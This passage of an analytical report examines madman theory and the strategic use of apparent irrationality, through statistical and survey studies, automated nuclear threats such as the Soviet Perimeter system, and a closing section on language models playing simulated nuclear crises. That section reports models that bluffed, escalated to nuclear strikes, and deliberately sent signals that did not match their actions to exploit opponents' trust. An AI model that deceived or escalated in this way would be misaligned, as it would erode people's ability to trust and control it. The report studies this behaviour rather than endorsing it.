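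McManus's best example of a helpful reputation is Hitler in 1938. That September, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man, and "he is half mad". Britain and France then let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. McManus argues that British officials gave way because they believed, or at least hoped, that Hitler was extreme only about uniting Germans under his rule.

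They were wrong, and a year later Britain was at war with Hitler. He had gained from seeming to have a limited obsession when his aims were much wider. A target can easily make this mistake because it has to judge what a leader will want next from how he behaves in the present dispute.

McManus presents the four cases only as a first check on whether her theory is plausible. She had little choice of cases, because few leaders have had clear reputations for madness in crises that historians can study closely. With only one leader of each kind, the effect of madness is also hard to separate from other differences between the cases. Hitler was dealing with democracies that badly wanted to avoid another war, while Gaddafi faced a superpower that could bomb Libya at little risk to itself.

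### Measuring reputations from the news

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, looked for the same effects across many more leaders. She measured their reputations by searching news reports for words that describe them as mad. According to the *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"*, she also adjusted for how many articles each leader would normally attract in a year. Otherwise, a leader might look madder simply because reporters wrote about him more.

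She then separated slight madman reputations from strong ones. In her yearly data, leaders had a slight reputation about 12 per cent of the time and a strong one about half a per cent.

Her test of deterrence used 62,384 observations, each pairing one leader with another in a particular year. She asked whether the first leader's country started a militarized dispute with the second's, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force. If a reputation for madness deters attackers, leaders with that reputation should face fewer disputes.

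In her test of crisis bargaining, she examined whether targets responded with military action in 759 disputes that had already begun. If seeming mad makes a leader's threats more frightening, fewer targets should respond this way to leaders who seem mad. Both tests controlled for other influences, such as each side's military power, whether it was a democracy, and how often its leader had recently started disputes.

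The table converts her corrected estimates into probabilities for a case that would otherwise carry the average risk in her data.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance per year that a given country starts a dispute with him | Chance that the target answers with military action when he starts one |
|---|---|---|
| Average case | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% |
| Strong | 6% | 59% |

A strong reputation seems to attract attacks. The uncertainty range around the 6 per cent figure is about 3 to 10 per cent, which is still several times the average. Leaders with strong reputations also had worse results in crises, though that estimate is less precise, with a range of 47 to 70 per cent. Leaders with a slight reputation were a little more likely to be targets. The apparent benefit of a slight reputation in crises, a fall from 42 to 35 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

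McManus suspected that the problem was a lack of credible assurance. If so, a reputation for madness should hurt a powerful country more than a weak one, because a target that gives way to a powerful country has more to fear from it later. In her first test of this idea, she miscoded the variable for each side's share of military power, and in 2020 she published corrected figures for the whole study. Most of her conclusions held, but the ones about military power changed.

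In the corrected results, a slight reputation for madness helps a leader in a crisis if his country has less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities. The benefit disappears for stronger countries, and the harm from a strong reputation grows with military power. This pattern fits the assurance explanation, but the deterrence results don't, because in those a reputation for madness did more harm to leaders of relatively weak countries. The only leaders who clearly gained were those with a slight reputation who led the weaker side, a group that includes no recent American president.

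### How far the results depend on the method

McManus reran the deterrence analysis more than twenty times with different samples, controls or ways of scoring reputations, and strong madman reputations were associated with more attacks every time. In one version she ignored quoted words, so that politicians calling an enemy mad would not affect his score. In others she used only news sources from outside the United States, or left out English-speaking Western countries.

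The crisis result is much weaker, because leaders with strong reputations started only about 15 of the 759 disputes. When McManus ignored quotations, the chance of a military response to such a leader rose only to about 50 per cent, not clearly different from the average of 42 per cent. On her continuous scale of madness, leaving out six extreme cases cut the effect by more than half and made it statistically insignificant. The effect almost disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years.

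A strong reputation also made no clear difference in disputes where the initiator was trying to change the status quo. Those disputes are the closest to compellence, which Nixon was attempting in Vietnam.

The results also depend on the cutoff between slight and strong madness. Under the main definition, strongly mad leaders were unusually restrained when someone else started a dispute, responding with military action only about 22 per cent of the time. If only the top 5 per cent count as strongly mad, the figure rises to about 67 per cent.

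An earlier version of the research, which scored reputations with five words and covered 1986 to 2005, led to a different conclusion about crises. LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage* reported that that version's result on military responses gave madman theory some support, while its other results suggested that seeming mad was a disadvantage.

Even the deterrence result depends heavily on a few leaders. Of the 20 observations that influenced it most, 12 involve Saddam Hussein, and most of the others involve Slobodan Milošević of Serbia or a leader of North Korea or Iran. The result may partly reflect how other governments treated a handful of hostile states after the Cold War.

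It is also hard to tell whether the reputation caused the attacks. Governments and newspapers may start calling a leader mad because a conflict with him is already under way. McManus reduced this problem by using each leader's reputation from the year before, but a long conflict could have shaped that too, and hostility between Iraq and the United States lasted for more than a decade. She also compared leaders with strong reputations to others who were similar in measurable ways, and found a smaller but still substantial effect. That comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as secret weapons programmes or private threats.

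Leaders may also choose a madman strategy because they are already in trouble, since they have little reason to act mad when ordinary threats are working. Those who try it may have a weak bargaining position or an unrealistic demand and would probably have done badly anyway, which would make the strategy look less effective than it is. McManus controlled for military power, but no dataset records how hopeless leaders thought their positions were at the time.

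News reports don't separate leaders who pretend to be unstable from those who are, either. The LSE article warned that real madness probably leads to strategic mistakes that a sane leader with the same reputation would avoid. When McManus left out disputes that looked like blunders, the crisis result barely changed. Such mistakes therefore don't seem to explain the result, although it remains fragile for the other reasons.

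Word counts also don't distinguish among her four kinds of madness. A leader obsessed with one province could get the same score as one who loses his temper at random. The study doesn't test whether slight madman reputations are situational and strong ones dispositional, though if they were, its results would broadly fit her theory.

Zeitzoff (2026) notes in *It's a Mad World* that leaders care about money and power, but also about status, grievances and their legacy, which are harder to measure. A decision that looks irrational to outsiders may serve a goal they haven't noticed. Opponents, like scholars, have to decide whether a leader has strange aims or isn't pursuing any aim consistently.

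Counting military responses is also a crude way to measure success in crises. It shows how often disputes became two-sided, which is only loosely related to who got what they wanted. A target that sends out warships may still make concessions later, and one that does nothing may be ignoring the threat.

### Survey experiments and the cost at home

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose who reads about a leader with a reputation for madness, so the groups should differ, on average, only in what they have read. In five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. This is clearer support for madman theory than most earlier research had found. But he also found that perceived madness brings significant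 disadvantages at home.

Schwartz's evidence on those costs came from surveys of the American public. In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, he explained that voters value competence and so tend to disapprove of a leader who seems crazy. Foreign governments can see this disapproval and may then doubt that the leader has enough support to carry out a threat or sustain a costly policy.

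In the dispute over the prize, even moderate opposition to A at home can stop a convincing performance from deterring B. After A's erratic act, B thought there was an 11.6 per cent chance that A was mad, which was enough to keep B away. If B also sees a 30 per cent chance that A's own public would stop a mad A from acting, the chance of disaster falls to 0.7 × 11.6, or 8.1 per cent. That is below the 9.1 per cent threshold, so B takes the prize.

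Schwartz thinks something like this happened with Trump's tariffs in 2025. After the American public and businesses reacted strongly against them, Trump paused many of them for 90 days, though no country had yet signed a deal. In May the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent without getting any specific, substantive concession in return. Schwartz argues that backing down may also have made Trump look less crazy than he wanted to.

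Public disapproval can also help the strategy by discouraging other sane leaders from imitating it. But it makes it harder for a leader to keep feigning madness long enough to win anything.

Other experimental work gives some evidence against madman theory. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023) argue that a threat is more credible when the leader seems capable, because observers think such a leader better understands the downsides of carrying it out. They tested this with a pilot conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare leaders whose characteristics vary at random. The early results gave some support to the idea that appearing reasoned and methodical makes a leader's threats more credible.

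This doesn't necessarily contradict Schwartz. A methodical leader who threatens something with serious but bearable consequences, such as a limited air strike, has presumably considered those consequences and accepted them. If he threatens nuclear war, people have reason to doubt him because he thinks so carefully. Competence may therefore make ordinary threats more credible, while madness may help with threats that no competent person would carry out.

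The surveys are better evidence that a reputation for madness hurts a leader at home than that it helps abroad. The respondents are ordinary Americans, whose approval a president needs, but they are only standing in for a foreign government when they judge whether a threat is credible. A government has advisers, intelligence reports and years of experience with the leader making the threat. It also has far more to lose than a survey respondent, which could make it more cautious or more stubborn. The findings about disapproval at home may not apply to dictatorships, where citizens might react differently or their reaction might matter less.

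An experimenter can also tell people that a leader has a reputation for madness, but a real leader has to acquire one, which Nixon failed to do. McManus left how leaders acquire such reputations to later research. Campbell-Seremetis takes up part of that question in a University of Chicago dissertation, with two surveys on how people judge whether foreign leaders are rational.

### Which reputations help and which hurt

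A madman reputation is most likely to help a leader who is seen as extreme about one issue and reasonable about everything else. The argument for this is strong, because such a leader's threats are believable and opponents expect him to stop once he has what he wants. But there is little direct evidence, and the clearest historical success is Hitler's in 1938. A reputation for reacting violently only when provoked may help a little. The statistical evidence that a reputation for mild madness helps comes only from leaders of weaker countries in crises, and it might not hold if reputations were measured differently.

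A reputation for madness on every issue probably hurts a leader. The most reliable finding in this research is that leaders with strong reputations for madness face more attacks. It is less certain that their reputations cause the attacks, and there is only weak evidence that such reputations do harm once a crisis has begun.

McManus (2025) also concludes, in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, that a reputation for madness rarely helps leaders in international politics. Her examples of partial success are leaders who seemed irrational only in certain situations. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles and then made new demands, and she thinks this unpredictability helped persuade Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kim Jong Un's unpredictability helped him get a meeting with Trump, which raised his prestige. Both gains were much smaller than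 the concessions Nixon wanted from Hanoi.

McManus thought Trump's reputation might deter China from attacking Taiwan, or Russia from attacking a NATO member, if they believed he might do anything in response. But the reputation could make Iran and North Korea more determined to keep their nuclear programmes, because they would fear that he meant to overthrow them whatever they did. In a nuclear crisis, it could even lead China or Russia to strike first. She concluded that Trump would have to show that his madness had limits and that he would keep to an agreement.

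In August 2026 Canada walked out of trade talks with the United States and announced tariffs in response to 50 per cent American tariffs. Zeitzoff reports that American demands in the talks ranged from the trucking industry to the status of the French language. Refusing these demands is likely to do heavy damage to Canada's economy, but Canada had little reason to think that a concession would end them.

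## Automated threats that remove the human decision

In an automated threat, a machine acts when certain conditions hold, without a further human decision. Such a machine could carry out a threat that no sane person would, without anyone having to seem mad. Pauly and McDermott allowed this as the one exception to their argument that somebody always has to choose nuclear war.

### Deciding before the other side moves

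In the dispute over the prize, A's threat fails because A has to decide whether to carry it out after B has moved. Suppose instead that A can first switch on a machine that will cause disaster if B tries to take the prize, and that nobody can switch the machine off. If B knows this, B stays away and A keeps a prize worth 10. If A leaves the machine off, B takes the prize and A gets 0. A sane A prefers 10 to 0, so B has no reason to doubt that A would switch it on.

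A person still decides, but does so at a time when the threat looks advantageous. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Delegating Destruction*. A leader may be unwilling to order a launch that would bring retaliation, but a computer will launch unless its programmers have made it take retaliation into account.

An off switch would undo the advantage, because A would use it as soon as B moved. Even a suspected switch weakens the threat. If B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A has kept one, B expects a 10 per cent chance of disaster from moving, which is just enough to keep B away. If B puts the chance of a switch at 95 per cent, B tries to take the prize.

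A machine that always responds also has the drawbacks of any threat of certain disaster. A could reduce the danger from stubborn opponents by programming the machine to respond only 12 per cent of the time, much like Schelling's box with the roulette wheel.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet engineers developed a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Its purpose was to let the country retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described the steps in a radio interview with Raz (2009):

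1. In a crisis, someone in the defence leadership turns the system on.
2. The system looks for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it finds any, it tries to contact the leadership. If it gets through, it shuts down.
4. If it gets no reply, the authority to launch passes to a junior official in a bunker.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers in the bunker rather than one. They would fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. In both accounts, Perimeter was semi-automatic. Sensors and communication links established that the leaders were probably dead, but a human still had to act.

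Soviet insiders have contradicted each other about that last step. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the researcher John Hines that the system was in place. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, so nobody had to push a button. He added that it was switched off and meant only for a crisis.

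The following September, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed this sensor trigger, but it "was never realized". His director and a senior party official had approved the design, but according to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the automatic system existed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains summaries of both interviews.

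*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gives a version somewhere between the two, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A small team had to carry out mechanical procedures at a radio station, and everything else was automatic. The General Staff would first send part of the codes that unlocked the missiles to the station.

A 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department in charge of military industry, supports Surikov. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) includes a copy. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis, had received too little attention. He would hardly have written this if the Soviet Union already had such a system.

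The nuclear historian Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also concludes that the leadership never gave the automatic mode enough support and that the system never operated in it. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Podvig's account is the most convincing of these because it rests partly on Soviet documents from the time, though he acknowledges that the Soviet record is fragmentary and that nobody knows how much freedom the people at the reserve command post would have had.

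The officer in the bunker might refuse to launch, but that possibility would weaken the threat less than one might expect. If an attacker thought there was an 85 per cent chance of refusal, a 15 per cent chance of retaliation would remain, which is more than enough to deter B in the dispute over the prize. For the attacker, a semi-automatic system is a threat that leaves something to chance, because retaliation depends on what one officer decides.

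### Why Moscow kept it secret

A threat can't deter someone who hasn't heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine, but an American bomber sets it off before the Soviets announce it. Belyakov understood the problem, and his document says in brackets that the adversary should be notified of the automated system. But the Soviet government never told the United States about Perimeter. Thompson said that George Shultz, the secretary of state when it came into operation, knew nothing of it.

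Thompson gave Raz three reasons why the Soviets kept the system secret. The Soviet government was so secretive that it didn't even tell its own arms negotiators. If the Americans had known about the system, they would have had a better chance of disabling or tricking it. And he thought the system was meant to restrain the Soviets themselves. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar may have only ten minutes to decide whether to fire before his missiles are destroyed. If he knows his country can retaliate even after his death, he can wait to find out whether the radar has picked up missiles or geese.

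Raz doubted this, since the United States had publicized its own missile defence programme as a deterrent. But other evidence suggests that Soviet planners valued the ability to wait. Podvig describes procedures under which leaders could unlock the launch system on an early warning and then hold back until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Even then, they could choose not to respond. Surikov, however, told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders didn't trust their forces to survive an attack and preferred to strike first, which would have made a reliable means of retaliation even more valuable.

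Perimeter couldn't intimidate the United States, which didn't know about it, so it provides little evidence about whether automated threats work. American arrangements relied more on people. According to Blair, military commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

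### The proposal for an American version

The idea of an American Dead Hand attracted attention in August 2019, when two deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed one in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They were worried about how little time a president would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. With newer weapons such as hypersonic cruise missiles, a president might have six minutes at most.

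Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess incoming weapons itself, so it might launch before any of them exploded.

Lowther and McGiffin also discussed three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, or put missiles near its adversaries to push them into arms control. They wrote that their main concern was not which option the country chose, and that AI was "no panacea".

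Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote *Delegating Destruction*, told Field that people tend to trust automated systems too much. In one study, pilots who had said they wouldn't believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence believed one in a simulator, and some remembered supporting evidence that hadn't existed. Horowitz also objected that an early-warning AI would have to learn from simulated data, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war with missiles. He thought the United States had little need for such a system while it could be sure that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) also argued against reviving the idea.

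Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of what a human can add. He was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when early-warning satellites indicated several missile launches from the United States. Petrov looked for visual confirmation, found none, and reported the alarm as false. Under the procedures Podvig describes, a mistake by Petrov could have started the chain of decisions that made a Soviet launch possible, but it would not have led to one automatically.

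Perimeter and the American proposal both deal with leaders who can't respond because they are dead or have run out of time. In the dispute over the prize, A is alive and well informed but would rather not bring on disaster. A machine could help with that problem too, but the threat it carried out would be much less believable to begin with. Few people doubt that a country might retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, but there is more reason to doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a neighbour's territory.

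### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested one of these less believable threats. Their survey experiments used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia still has a large nuclear arsenal. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

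Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, with a computer rather than Putin making the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on. All respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support Britain crossing it.

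The researchers ran the experiment three times. For the second survey, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. They used this milder wording again with members of parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 MPs |
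| **Date** | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| **Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem more likely?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| **Did it make people less willing to cross the line?** | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it make an accident seem more likely?** | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

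In Study 1, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. But 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's duty to defend a NATO ally and to a belief among some respondents that Russia was bluffing. Respondents found a vaguer nuclear threat from Russia, used in another version, less credible and less effective than the explicit ones.

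The effect on willingness to back down in Study 2 went in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. Respondents in that survey could more easily imagine that Putin had kept an override, which in theory should weaken the threat. But the two public samples don't differ enough to show that this is the reason.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that an automated threat would make people see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. Study 1 found no significant effect on any of these. They think any explicit nuclear threat may already have pushed people close to the end of the scale. If so, automating a threat adds less than they expected to the hostility that the same threat would provoke without automation.

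The rise in perceived accident risk leaves B with hardly any more reason to give way than before. In the dispute over the prize, adding 12.3 percentage points to the chance of disaster after an attempt makes an attempt worth 13.5 less to B, but adding 13 points to the chance of an accident when B complies makes complying worth 13 less.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could instead make a target more likely to back down. This would make sense if Russia turned the machine off once NATO gave way, because complying would then end the danger. But Putin's threat in the survey doesn't promise that Russia would turn it off, and madman reputations have a similar weakness.

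### Why MPs gave way to a threat they found no more credible

The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Automation made them less willing to cross the line, even though they thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify giving way. If B is sure that the chance of disaster is 39 per cent, an attempt on the prize is worth 10 − 110 × 0.39 = −32.9. If B thinks the chance is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent, the average is still 39 per cent and the attempt is worth the same. The explanation therefore requires MPs to dislike unknown odds for their own sake, as Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people do.

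The difficulty of reasoning with a computer could also make the expected disaster worse. The survey asked how likely Russia was to use at least one nuclear weapon, and MPs may have thought that Putin would be more likely than a computer to stop after the first. Suppose B loses 100 in a disaster if a person is in charge and 130 if a machine is. At the same 39 per cent risk, an attempt is worth −32.9 to B against the person and −44.6 against the machine. B would be more reluctant to defy the machine without thinking it any more likely to launch.

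The other reason Schwartz and Horowitz suggest is that MPs may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public because an automated nuclear threat was unprecedented. In Powell's formula, this reduces what a side loses by giving way. If B would lose 5 in reputation by giving way to an ordinary threat but only 2 by giving way to an automated one, B's resolve falls from 15/110 (13.6 per cent) to 12/110 (10.9 per cent), even though the two threats are equally credible.

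This explanation fits the pattern slightly better. MPs have to justify themselves to voters, and when MPs and the public were given the same wording, only the MPs became significantly less willing to cross the line. Both public samples also thought that automation made nuclear use more likely, so voters might well accept the excuse. However, the public became less willing in Study 1, even though it had nobody to make excuses to. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask MPs how sure they are of their estimates and how they think voters would judge a retreat.

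A third possibility is that the nine-point difference, about ten of the 117 MPs, arose by chance. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time on a single question, but MPs answered three main questions. If the answers were independent, at least one would show such a difference by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

Reading both versions may also have led MPs to guess what the researchers were looking for. But if they had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have rated the automated threat as more credible too.

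### Proving that a threat is automated

Respondents were told that two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's machine existed. A real government would have only Putin's announcement and whatever its spies could find out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that proving such a machine exists would be very difficult. States are unlikely to share the source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control over important decisions, so others will suspect that they haven't done so.

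A demonstration wouldn't show whether a threat is automatic. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, it was a rehearsal of Perimeter, in which a radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. An observer can see a missile take off without knowing whether a person or a machine gave the order. Decades later, even people with access to the designers and documents disagree about how much of Perimeter was automatic.

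Showing that the machine has no off switch is even harder. If A let B's engineers inspect it, they might confirm that it works, but they couldn't rule out a second set of controls somewhere else. They would also learn what its sensors respond to, and B could use this to take the prize without setting it off.

All this makes it tempting to bluff. Suppose that B defies an ordinary threat 47 per cent of the time and an automated one 42 per cent of the time, roughly the levels of support for crossing the line in Study 1. A's average payoff depends on what it has really done:

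- If A makes an ordinary threat and backs down when B defies it, A gets 0.53 × 10 = 5.3.
- If A falsely claims to have a machine, and B believes it, A gets 0.58 × 10 = 5.8.
- If A really switches on a machine that always responds, A gets 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 100 = −36.2.

A does best by lying. B can work this out, so it has good reason to doubt any claim A makes. As with erratic behaviour, the claim stops working when too many sane actors can copy it. Lying also gains A only 0.5, which may not be worth the loss of trust if B finds out.

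Schwartz and Horowitz describe some circumstances that would make a leader's claim to have automated a threat easier to believe. A leader who is losing a war may be desperate enough to take the risk, and a dictator who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine to a human delegate. Announcing the claim publicly stakes the leader's reputation on it, because people will be more sceptical next time if he is caught bluffing, while a truthful threat may make later ones more believable. Recent progress in AI also helps, since few people would now doubt that a state could build such a system.

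They add that a claim needn't fully convince its target, since their results suggest that a reasonable chance that the machine exists might make governments think harder about backing down. The theory supports this, since B gives way once it sees a 9.1 per cent chance of disaster. But the experiments didn't test how much a doubtful claim would achieve, because every respondent who read about the machine also read that it was real. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a target that thinks a claim is 30 per cent likely to be true would raise its estimate of nuclear use by only 3.7 points, compared with 12.3 in Study 1.

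### Turning up the autonomy

A government can also delegate only part of a decision to machines. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. During the fighting, players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment.

These players used autonomy much as Schelling thought governments could use a series of trip wires. A person approves each attack at a low level of autonomy, but at a higher level the weapon may fire before anyone can stop it, so the other side has to be more careful around it. A player can raise the level one step and wait to see what happens, which is less drastic than switching on a doomsday machine.

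In the same war game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals during a confrontation, especially those meant to calm things down. A higher setting may therefore increase the risk of accidents along with the force of the threat.

The game shows that people will use autonomy settings as a signal, but an opponent may not receive it. The settings are in software, and from a distance an autonomous ship may look the same at every level. RAND also found that crewed systems might be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. That fits Schelling's view of the American troops in Europe, who were easy to see and whose deaths would have been hard for Washington to ignore.

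### Commitments to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers have promised not to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called this an informal agreement and urged a legally binding one with more countries. Britain and France have also made public commitments of some kind.

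The US defence authorization act that Biden signed in December 2024 includes a related statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action. The statement sets no penalty for departing from this policy.

Promises of human control can allow a good deal of automation. Perimeter, as Podvig describes it, kept a human in the chain of command, so a government with a similar system could say that people still made the decision. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would fit less easily with the American policy, because a machine would carry out responses the president had chosen beforehand, with no human action at the time.

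Schwartz and Horowitz want countries that sign a binding agreement to write it into their domestic law. They concede that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for much the same reasons that a state would struggle to prove it had automated a threat. They think a formal promise would still help by adding to the consequences of breaking it. They also suggest that governments announce that they will impose sanctions on anyone they catch building such a system. Finally, they suggest that nuclear powers make their forces better able to survive a first strike, so that fewer of them feel they need an automated system.

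A government that has promised to keep humans in control is also less convincing if it later bluffs that it has handed the decision to a machine, because it would be admitting that it had broken its promise. Russia, which makes the threat in the Estonia experiments, has made no such promise.

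## How language models used unpredictability in simulated nuclear crises

Unlike a machine that carries out a threat by rule, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) can choose when to threaten, bluff or back down. Researchers have studied these choices by having models play national leaders in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), ran five models, all now long out of date, through wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

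*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study most directly relevant to madman theory. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games simulating nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all, and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool and won the fewest games.

### How the game worked

Two models lead fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, in a dispute over territory. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and Beta has the larger army. Each turn, both models assess the situation and forecast the other's next move. They then publicly signal what they intend to do and privately choose what they will actually do. The two models' actions take effect at the same time.

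The models pick from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). They see a description of each option but not its score. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850. The side with the higher-scoring action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a side that gets five points ahead wins outright.

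Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whichever side held more territory then would win.

Payne also added accidents. When a side took an action that scored 125 or more, the level at which nuclear threats begin, the action had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, depending on how high the model playing that side had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental. At 10 per cent a turn, a side that spent ten turns at the nuclear level would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

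### Three styles of play

The table's win counts exclude games a model played against itself. A signal and an action match if their scores are within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| **Won without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Won with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
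| **Action matched signal** | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| **Action went further than signal** | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| **Action fell short of signal** | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| **Opponents rated its signals not credible** | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| **Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy** | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| **Average error when forecasting opponents** | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |

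Gemini was as likely to do less than it had signalled as to do more, and it exceeded its signals at every level of the scale. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In another passage it distinguished between performing for the cameras and making a cold-blooded move. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, compares this with Nixon's madman theory, though it calls Gemini ruthless rather than unhinged.

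Claude was much more selective. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, they exceeded its signals 70 per cent of the time, and above 500 they did so 60 per cent of the time. Payne thinks Claude built up trust at low stakes and exploited it at high ones. Some of Claude's explanations support this view, including one in which it wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

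The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The conventional options all score between 3 and 100, so a model could announce military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80), and still be counted as matching its signal. Most of the nuclear options are 100 or more points apart, so a difference of one option usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the results by how extreme the action was also exaggerates the pattern, because even a model that strayed from its signals at random would tend to have overshot on its most extreme turns. But Claude overshot more often than it undershot overall, by 17.8 per cent to 10.5 per cent, so the tendency was probably real.

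GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually signalled moderate actions and took them, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four such games against other models, and in one of them Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for the full 40 turns.

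In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 always used tactical nuclear weapons or went further. The average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. Its opponents still predicted restraint. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, Gemini predicted that fear of Gemini's nuclear superiority would lead GPT-5.2 to mobilize its conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

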